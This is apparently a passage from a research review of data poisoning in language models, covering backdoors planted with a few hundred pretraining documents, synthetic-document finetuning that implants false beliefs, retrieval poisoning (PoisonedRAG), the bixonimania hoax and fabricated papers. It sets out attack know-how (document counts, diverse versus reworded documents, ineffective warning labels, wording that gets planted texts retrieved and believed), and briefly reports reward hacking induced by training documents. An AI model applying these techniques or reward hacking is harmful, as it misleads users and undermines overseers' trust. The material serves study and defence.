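The experiment gives a direct reason to judge backdoor risk by the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. In the smallest model's standard corpus, 100 documents made up 0.0014% of the text, and the attack failed. In the largest model's corpus, 250 documents worked even though they made up only 0.00016%, a share almost nine times smaller. Results from the earlier gibberish attack are roughly consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and Souly and colleagues saw one with 420,000 but not with 168,000.

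The estimated size of the medical attack also depends on whether the share of false text or the number of false articles matters. Alber and colleagues calculated that poisoning the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles. They applied their share of 0.001% to two trillion tokens, which gives 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. If the number of articles matters instead, the roughly 1,750 that affected their own model might be enough. Their experiment cannot show which estimate is right, because they did not hold the number of articles fixed while enlarging the corpus.

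### Could 250 documents make a model believe a lie?

Reports of the 250-document result often described it in broad terms. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that a few malicious files could teach a model to "behave in unexpected or harmful ways" when a particular phrase appeared. Although she mentioned the trigger phrase, a reader could easily conclude that 250 web pages would make a chatbot repeat a false claim about a politician or a medicine.

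The researchers did not test that. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the paper's authors, wrote in a summary with the same title that 250 documents can produce a backdoor in a model of any size. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The paper is less consistent. Its title refers to poisoning attacks in general, and its conclusion says attacks become easier as models grow. But it also says the team explored only a narrow set of backdoors, and it leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more data. An appendix separates belief manipulation from attacks that simply make a model's output collapse, as the gibberish attack does.

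A false claim is probably harder to plant than a trigger phrase, because the corpus also contains true text that contradicts the claim. Only the attacker uses the trigger phrase, so every document that contains it continues with gibberish, and the model learns no other way to continue. Adding clean text doesn't change this, because it doesn't contain the trigger.

To change a well-documented fact, an attacker would need something like a fixed share of the pages that state it, so the number of false pages required grows with the corpus. Suppose that a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 10,000 pages that correctly give the atomic number of gold as 79, and someone adds 250 pages that give it as 78. The false pages are then 2.4% of all the pages that state the number. A similar corpus of six trillion tokens would contain about 230,000 correct pages, and the same 250 false ones would make up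 0.1%. Matching the correct pages would take 10,000 false pages in the first corpus and about 230,000 in the second.

If the argument is right, the opposite is true for a data void. The name of an invented war or disease works much like a trigger, so a few hundred documents might be enough to change a model, whatever the size of the corpus. The Bicholim Conflict, an invented war, was in such a void for five years.

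A language model doesn't simply count pages, so this reasoning needs evidence. Some evidence comes from the later stages of training, where developers supply text that contradicts the poison. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, and jailbreaking was the only one that did not measurably survive. It was also the only one that safety training directly contradicted, by giving the model safe answers to harmful requests. The researchers suggest another possible reason, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

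Souly and colleagues also weakened a backdoor that made models switch to German, by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. Because these examples came after the poisoned ones, the result doesn't show what would happen if true and false text were mixed throughout pretraining.

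The medical study is compatible with competition between true and false pages, even though its topics were well documented and false text making up 0.001% of the corpus had an effect. Alber and colleagues measured whether harmful statements became more frequent, and a small amount of false text could make a model occasionally repeat false claims while usually giving the right answer. Occasional errors could still injure a patient, and they are a more realistic danger than a model that always gives the wrong answer.

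Churina and colleagues continued the training of finished models on false statements and found that the models' preferences shifted more on common facts than on specialised ones. If true text protected a fact in proportion to how often it appeared, preferences on common facts should have shifted less. One possible explanation is that a model starts with a strong preference for the right answer to a common question, so that preference has further to fall. At high poison ratios, the new training text also contained few or no true statements about the chosen facts, whereas correct pages in a real pretraining corpus would keep counteracting the false ones. At a ratio of 100%, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens.

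*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the closest later test of how the number of documents per false claim affects a model's beliefs. Qwen3-8B, a finished model, was trained further on documents asserting 40 false facts. Its belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500. Even in this concentrated training, 500 documents per fact failed to implant most of the facts. Because the experiment started from a finished model, it cannot show how many documents an attacker would need in a pretraining corpus.

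Since then, broader questions about pretraining have received more attention than this one. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the share of corrupted text to a model's general ability to predict clean text, but does not measure whether a particular attack succeeds. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines how AI agents act. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to settle the question, which is to plant the same number of false documents in corpora of several sizes, once for a well-documented fact and once for an invented subject.

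## What a model does with a falsehood it has learned, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have mostly tested poisoned models by asking about the planted claim itself. A model that wrongly gives 78 as the atomic number of gold may have learned only how to finish one sentence, or it may also use 78 to work out how many electrons a gold atom has. In the second case, the error affects answers that nobody thought to check. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested how far a false fact affects a model's answers beyond the wording it was trained on.

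### Training on documents from an invented world

AI safety researchers sometimes plant false facts in models they control. For example, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers using such models to test methods of detecting lies. The usual technique is synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of plausible documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true, and the researchers train the target model on them as if they were raw web text.

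Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply this training changes a model. They chose 24 false facts of four kinds:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
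- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

For each claim, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The description for one false claim, that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, included an invented discoverer called Elena Marconi, a study of 14 million trades, and brain scans that supposedly explained the effect. A language model then used each description to write many kinds of documents, and revised each document.

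The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 such documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because models trained on the documents alone tended to mention the false fact when answering unrelated questions. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model.

They compared this training with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 persuasive assertions of the false fact, all written by Anthropic's model Claude. Mechanistic editing alters the particular parameters that link a subject to a fact.

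### Whether the model uses the false fact

One of the 24 false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model would apply it, the researchers set practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and requested rough estimates of things that depend on oven temperature, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true or the false fact, and the researchers left out responses that did not clearly fit either.

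The models trained on synthetic documents and the prompted models often used the false facts in all three kinds of test, but the edited models mostly did not. When the researchers asked one trained model to improve a trading program, it cited Marconi's research and wrote code around three Fibonacci price levels. The request had mentioned that traders' orders seemed to cluster at certain levels, but not Marconi or Fibonacci. The false law of gravity also changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although all the documents were in English, the models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

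In a further test, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made some sets much more repetitive than others. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description gave false answers to direct questions about as often as the other models, but were much less likely to apply the false fact elsewhere. Someone who wants a model to reason from a falsehood would therefore do better to plant many different documents than many rewordings of one.

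### Challenging the model

The researchers then tried to get the models to abandon the false facts. They told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and used Claude to argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often dropped the claim, but the models trained on documents usually kept it, and some produced counterarguments with details from the invented world.

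More time to reason did not help either. The team planted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and asked it to look for contradictions. It gave false answers about as often after long reasoning as after none, and it changed its position partway through in no more than about 10% of cases. Current training may be at fault, because it gives models little practice in questioning what they have learned.

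Egregious falsehoods held up less well. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing in only one of these formats would have given a misleading result.

### Looking inside the model

A model might also act as if a claim were true while still representing it internally as false. To check, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. They trained the probe on general knowledge and applied it to the planted facts. For all but the most egregious ones, it tended to classify the false version as true and the true version as false. It did the same for the prompted models, which abandoned their claims under pressure, so this result is weak evidence of a lasting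 change.

A stricter probe searched for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. The team planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection may not mean that the model treats the statement as false, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, which used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do.

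### Credible sources and warning labels

People who plant documents for human readers choose their sources carefully, as the KGB did when it attributed its AIDS story to a well-known American scientist. The source seems to matter much less when the documents are used to train a model. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, and found no clear difference in the results. Stating the false claim clearly and consistently across the documents mattered more.

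The plausibility of the fact itself mattered much more. The researchers measured the probability that the original model assigned to each false answer before any training. On most tests, that probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the model learned the facts.

The researchers also put a warning at the top of every document, saying it was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false claims. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the others. The model easily recognised the warning when shown a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, but this did not stop it from learning the falsehood in training.

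One instruction did work: an order to pretend that a list of false facts was true. The team trained a model on chats that began with this order, then removed the order before testing, and the model no longer gave the false answers. The researchers suggest that it had learned to play a part when told to, without changing how it answered normally. The same order was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

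These results suggest that a warning banner on an archived hoax would not reliably keep a model from learning the hoax. They are weaker evidence about fact-checking articles, because those dispute a claim throughout, while the labelled documents presented it as true in every line after the warning.

### Doubts about how deep the change goes

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* cautions that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role or accept a claim in some contexts but not others. Slocum and colleagues tested for both possibilities, but only in the situations they thought of.

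Training documents can affect what a model does as well as what it says. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could change how often a model did it.

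In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to prevent a known side effect in which models that learn to cheat start to misbehave in other ways. The models described reward hacking in favourable terms, but once they had learned to cheat, they still misbehaved more widely. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents are good at adding new associations but unreliable at overriding old ones. This fits the weaker results for egregious facts, and it means a model can answer questions as if it held a planted belief while older associations continue to shape what it learns next.

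The amount of training may matter too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact with a version trained on a few hundred documents per fact. In the second version, the facts were supposed to apply only when the prompt listed them, and the model abandoned them more easily in long arguments. The training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

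### Repeating a falsehood until the answer flips

Churina and colleagues used smaller models and much simpler facts. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 subjects. The statements imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum comments and academic prose. The table shows how the models' answers changed with the share of false statements.

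| False statements in the training text | Responses giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a maximum of about 64% |

The paper's summary gives the figure of more than 55% for every ratio from 50% upwards, but the detailed results support it only for the two highest ratios. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout, so the false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than unclear ones. Models often favoured the right answer through a long stretch of training and then switched to the wrong one within a few checkpoints.

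A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and the researchers estimated its provisional answer after each one to find where the change appeared. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the shift towards false answers was concentrated in layers 25 to 36, though this varied by fact. The model switched from "zebra" to "okapi" as early as layer 9, but from "cheetah" to "tiger" only after layer 26.

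The team then copied the internal state of an unpoisoned model into the poisoned one, one layer at a time. This restored the right preference in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers. That is partly expected, because the state copied from a late layer already contains most of the unpoisoned model's answer. The experiment shows where the poisoned model comes to prefer the false answer, but not necessarily where it stores the false fact.

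The models showed some sign of reasoning from the false facts. Early in training, a model that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium, 4 instead of 2, gave the explanation that helium has four protons. Later the wrong answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repetition. The models' scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, while those of models trained on unpoisoned statements fell only slightly. Yet the largest model improved on a logic test, and the paper doesn't convincingly explain why.

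In Russian, the poisoned models gave fewer right answers, but more of their wrong answers were unclear than repeated the planted falsehood. Slocum and colleagues had found no such weakening of a planted falsehood across languages, perhaps because they used a model ten times as large and far more varied documents.

### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, asked whether a model's answer about a fact predicts the decisions that depend on it. They invented a game in which a player sees eight cards with city names, such as Paris and Berlin, and must pick the capital of France. The player's only source of information is a language model, which the player can ask seven yes-or-no questions. Each time, the player asks whether the capital is in a different group of four cities, then finally picks the card that best fits the answers.

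The player is a simple program with a fixed rule and no knowledge of geography, so only the model's answers can change its choice. The groups overlap so that one wrong answer can't lead it to the wrong card. For Berlin to beat Paris, the model usually has to give at least three wrong answers to the four questions that separate them.

Before the game, the researchers trained eight models on short sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each chosen country. They trained matching models on true statements. They then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the true and false capitals as endings for a sentence. The poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of these direct tests. In the game, the player chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matching models. The table gives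 the results for four of the eight models, with the number of parameters in billions at the end of each name.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital chosen in the game: true training | False capital chosen in the game: false training | Right capital chosen in the game: true training | Right capital chosen in the game: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
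| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

The game's tolerance for errors explains only part of this gap. The smallest poisoned model had always preferred the false capital in the direct tests, but on single questions that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for unpoisoned models.

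A likely explanation is that the training text in the Qwen2.5 runs used only five sentence patterns, and the direct tests used similar sentences. Slocum and colleagues had found that repetitive text changes a model's direct answers without teaching it to apply the false fact. Many of these models may have learned to complete sentences about France without learning much about the country. Nobody has yet repeated the game with models trained on varied documents.

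The false statements also caused other errors. With all eight models, the player chose the right capital less often, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The largest drop was with Gemma-2-9B, where choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city, and anyone looking at that choice would have no reason to connect it with the planted claim.

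A model could also answer the direct test correctly and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases. In the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which training on false statements changed the player's choice from the true capital to the false one. The training had greatly narrowed the gap between the two probabilities, a shift that the ΔLL of Churina and colleagues would detect.

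In a smaller experiment, the form of the question determined whether the false fact affected the answer. When the researchers asked a poisoned model only for the currency of Chile's capital, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they asked it to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Only four prompts to one model met all the conditions for this comparison, so the result shows that such an error can happen, but not how often. It suggests that asking a model to write out intermediate steps can make it use a learned falsehood that would otherwise not affect its answer.

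### Trying to correct the model

The false capitals persisted through further training on text that left out the affected countries. In one test of 165 prompts, the number of responses that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146.

Training on the right capitals corrected the direct answers but could worsen performance in the game. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, false statements had completely replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, the player found the right capital only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Before correction, it had succeeded in more than 80% of games. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

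Correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer yes-or-no questions, since their answers had become almost uninformative. The planted capital was rarely the problem, as the player chose it in only 25 of 825 games. When true statements had remained in the training text alongside the false ones, accuracy fell much less, from 88.8% to 82.7%. Each experiment had only three runs, and in similar tests with other models, correction also harmed models that had never learned the false facts. The large loss may therefore be specific to this setup, but a developer who checked only the direct answers would have missed it.

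### The Australian bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used false claims that people had actually spread. In January 2020, during a disastrous fire season, police in New South Wales, Australia, published figures on bushfire offences. The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020) reproduces the statement. Since 8 November, police had taken legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people. They had charged 24 people with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match, as CNN (2020) also reported.

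Facebook posts turned this into more than 180 arrests for arson. Better-known accounts also spread the claim. AAP's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* quotes a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. that "more than 180 alleged arsonists have been arrested". The number was genuine, so anyone who looked for it would find a police source, but the posts were wrong about what the police had done to those people and why.

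The researchers trained one set of models on passages from the posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. The model is Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson.

Claims of arrests for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15. Models trained on the corrected posts often described the charges correctly but still gave a wrong number, such as 14.

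In the posts, the inflated number and the word "arrests" always appeared together. To separate their effects, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the word separately, and collected 12 answers for each combination.

| Training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
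| 183 people, charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the number and the story separately. Some answers gave the correct number of people, 24, but falsely claimed that police had arrested them for arson. A reader who checked the figure would probably accept such an answer.

As training continued, the models trained on the false posts repeated the exact false number less often, but most of their answers were still too high. When the researchers asked how many people faced charges for deliberately lit fires, 22 of 48 replies gave 183 partway through training, but only 3 of 48 did at the end, when many gave 133 instead. The researchers also checked whether the number in each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure was 24, so both results should have been no. Wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, because a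 model can stop giving an exact figure and still give a large one. The posts were not the only cause, since models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong by the end. None of the final models gave the true figure.

When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests. Accurate text in the prompt can evidently override a learned falsehood, at least in a model this small.

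### How concentrated the false text was

All these experiments started with fully pretrained models, and most used far more false text than an outsider could expect to get into a model's training data.

| Experiment | Model size in parameters | False text | Its share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion in the main tests | About 20 million tokens per fact | About half of the documents |
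| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Repeated statements about 52 subjects | 10% to 100% of the statements |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 0.5 to 48 billion | 1,000 short statements per fact | About 35% of tokens in the two smallest models |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 1.5 billion, according to the appendix | 100 passages, or 4,500 tokens | 1.76% of tokens |

Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began giving false answers after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents per fact, at least eight times the 250 documents that are enough to plant a simple backdoor. Twenty million tokens would be only about 0.0003% of a six-trillion-token corpus, but nobody knows whether they would have the same effect among so much other text. Churina and colleagues reported that preferences shifted after 100,000 tokens, but that figure may be too low. They equate it with 1,000 training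 steps, while their stated settings allow up to 1,024 tokens per step, or about a million in all.

The bushfire experiment used the least false text, though it tested only one story on what was probably a very small model. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the method worked at least as well on the larger ones, so larger models are not necessarily safer. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with invented chats instead of documents. But all these models are much less capable than the strongest of 2026, which may be better at detecting contradictions.

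Continued training also gives false text an advantage because it comes last, with no later pages to counteract it. The correction experiments show that true statements can reverse a direct answer. Zhang and colleagues planted false claims during pretraining, but they measured only which answer their models preferred, not whether the models reasoned from it.

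## False pages in search-connected chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Even a model that learned no falsehoods in training can give a false answer if it searches the web. For that to happen, the search has to select a false page and the model has to rely on it:

chance that the page changes an answer = chance that the search selects it × chance that the model then relies on it

If a search returns a false page for one in ten questions on the page's subject, and the model follows the page in half of those cases, the page changes one answer in twenty. The search must return the page and the model must follow it, so neither persuasive text nor a top ranking is enough on its own.

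### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested both conditions together in the laboratory. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering questions from fetched documents. The researchers used three public text collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from web pages. For each collection they chose 100 questions with short factual answers. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question and wrote five short texts supporting it, which the researchers added to the collection. In one text, Tim Cook had left Apple to become chief executive of OpenAI.

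To answer a question, the system turned the question and every passage in the collection into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. It then scored each passage by multiplying the two lists, number by number, and adding up the results:

score = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + q₃t₃ + …

Here the q's are the numbers for the question and the t's are the numbers for the passage. The model received the five passages with the highest scores.

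| Collection | Passages | Right answers before the attack, PaLM 2 | Planted answers after it, PaLM 2 | Planted answers after it, GPT-4 | False share of the five retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 92% | 89% |

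A program counted the attack as successful if the planted answer appeared anywhere in the response. For GPT-4 on the Natural Questions, this method gave a success rate of 97%, but the researchers found a rate of 92% when they read the responses themselves.

The five false texts were a tiny share of the 2.7 million in the collection, but they made up nearly all of the five passages the model received. The experiment therefore shows that these models, which date from 2023, followed retrieved text when almost all of it agreed, but not that they would have followed one false page over several accurate ones. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which presents a rival method, PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts outnumber those with the right answer among the passages retrieved.

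The researchers also tried some defences, including rewording the input and screening for text with high perplexity, and found them insufficient. Perplexity screening is good at finding gibberish, but fluent prose from a language model is very predictable, so it can pass the screen.

The laboratory search was simpler than a public search engine, which also ranks pages partly by factors such as a site's reputation. The researchers also put their texts directly into the collection, so they didn't have to get a page indexed.

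### What makes a model rely on a page

Zou and colleagues compared their texts with other kinds of planted text, again adding five for each question. The table gives PaLM 2's results on Natural Questions.

| Planted text | False share of the five retrieved passages | Questions that got the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but offers no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to match questions | 99% | 1% |
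| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A statement of the false answer, with nothing added to raise its score | 48% | 69% |
| A statement of the false answer that also closely matches the question | 96% | 97% |

The first two rows show that selection alone has almost no effect. The texts in the fourth row are the closest to plausible false documents, since they simply reported something untrue. They took about half of the places and still changed 69% of the answers, probably because many of the remaining passages did not contain the right answer either. On HotpotQA, texts of this kind filled nearly all the places without any help and changed every answer.

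In these tests a page persuaded the model by answering the question directly. A professional style may also help a false claim, but it may not be necessary. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, quotes a researcher named Omar, who found that models make more errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor had written it. The fact-checking site Lenz cites a press summary of a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which models accepted false medical claims both in realistic medical notes and in social media discussions.

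Slocum and colleagues had found no clear benefit from citing real institutions in training documents. The two results are compatible, because a model can take account of a page's style when it reads the page in its prompt, but may not do so when it is trained on the page.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how information gets into chatbots. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink. They described it in two posts on the blogging site Medium and in two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). She told Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she first consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless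 as possible.

The team left many clues that the work was fake. The condition's name was wrong, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and the university listed for him did not exist.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), went online on 6 May. Its sober abstract describes a randomised trial in which 50 people spent up to twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks, and reports a significant increase in pigmentation around their eyes. A specialist would have noticed that the light's stated wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, are green to red rather than blue. The abstract also mentions "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", although the Fitzpatrick scale goes from I to VI.

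The jokes become obvious further into the paper. The methods section of *Bixonimania* says that the team recruited "fifty made-up individuals", and later calls them "very made-up". The paper attributes its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and to the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published anything about the disease.

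Osmanovic Thunström expected some kind of filter to stop the preprints and thought there were too few blog posts to matter, but she says chatbots picked up both. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats chatbot answers from April 2024 that Chris Stokel-Walker collected for *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini gave excessive blue light as the cause, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it.

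### The paper that cited it

In November 2024 the invented disease appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India.

The three dermatologists had found that patients with worse dark circles spent more time on screens, averaging 3.1 hours for mild cases and 6.6 for severe ones. Right after discussing screen time, they wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and cited a source. The hoax offered a possible explanation for the pattern in their data, which may be why nobody questioned it.

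Anyone who opened the preprint could see the jokes, but the *Cureus* paper contained none, and the text around its false sentence appeared to be ordinary clinical research. Like a planted document, the paper was mostly true and false in one place, although nothing suggests an intent to deceive. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is circular citation with an extra step, since a chatbot could now cite a reviewed paper whose only evidence for the disease was the hoax.

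*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*, "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real", came out on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content", almost two years after posting it.

### Search or training?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text gets from Common Crawl into a model's training, but the chatbots' first answers almost certainly depended on live search. The team's first blog post went up in mid-March 2024, and chatbots were describing the disease in April, which is too soon for a newly trained model.

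If a user asks what bixonimania is, a chatbot may also treat the disease as real and make up a description. But some of the questions mentioned only eyelid colour and blue light, and a chatbot could hardly have produced the same invented name by chance.

The later answers are harder to explain because they could have come from search or from training data. By 2025 the posts and preprints had been online long enough to enter new training corpora, and the *Cureus* paper may have entered them too. Asking the same model the same questions with search turned off would distinguish the two sources.

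After the hoax became public, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Search could explain this as well, because a search for the name would now return articles about the hoax, including a Wikipedia page. The companies might also have corrected their systems directly.

### What the jokes show

The experiment does not show that a text with the form of a scientific paper will fool a chatbot whatever the paper says. The first preprint appeared only near the end of April 2024, and the second came after that month, so the earliest answers may have relied on the blog posts, which did not look like science. The team also did not invent a second disease and describe it only in casual posts, which would have shown how much the preprints added.

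The position of the jokes also matters, because a model may be given only a few passages of a document. The abstract alone would have contained a strange title and some odd skin types, but not the funding statement that mentions Sideshow Bob.

The evidence is clearer for the human readers. Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. The reviewers at *Cureus* evidently did not check the reference either, and the SCIgen papers were apparently also published unread. A careful fake without jokes would be harder for people to spot, and it would presumably have fooled chatbots at least as well.

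### Fabricated papers in Google Scholar

Bixonimania was a single hoax, and its author confessed, but a larger number of doubtful papers reach scholarly search engines because people generate them with chatbots and don't say so. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024) describes a search for papers containing one of two phrases typical of ChatGPT, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". An author who leaves in such a phrase probably hasn't read the whole paper.

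The search found 227 papers. The researchers read them and judged that 139 had used a chatbot without disclosing it, in a way that might deceive readers.

| Where the 139 papers appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| Journals outside the main citation databases | 89 |
| Journals in those databases | 19 |
| University databases of student papers | 19 |
| Working papers, mostly preprints | 12 |

More than half of the papers dealt with computing, the environment or health. Most existed in several copies. The researchers found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environment papers at 56, on sites that included ResearchGate and X. A journal that retracts such a paper therefore removes only one of the copies.

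Google Scholar lists these papers next to reputable research because its requirements for inclusion are mainly technical. Anyone can upload a paper for it to index, whether or not they hold a scientific post. Users cannot limit the results to peer-reviewed work. The researchers worry about what they call "evidence hacking", the coordinated manipulation of the evidence that a society relies on.

The study found no campaign of that kind, and it did not test whether chatbots repeat claims from the papers. A paper generated with ChatGPT may also contain true statements. The count of 139 has no denominator, and it includes only papers whose authors carelessly left in a telltale phrase, which an author who wanted to plant a false finding would delete. The true number is certainly higher, but nobody can calculate it from this sample.

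infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, published as a letter to *The Lancet*. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist, and fabricated citations had increased twelvefold in two years. A publisher can catch these by looking up each reference in a catalogue, as the Wikipedia editor ShelfSkewed did for the Bicholim Conflict. The *Cureus* paper would have passed that check because the bixonimania preprints did exist, and someone had to open them to see that they were fake.

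### The hot-dog champion

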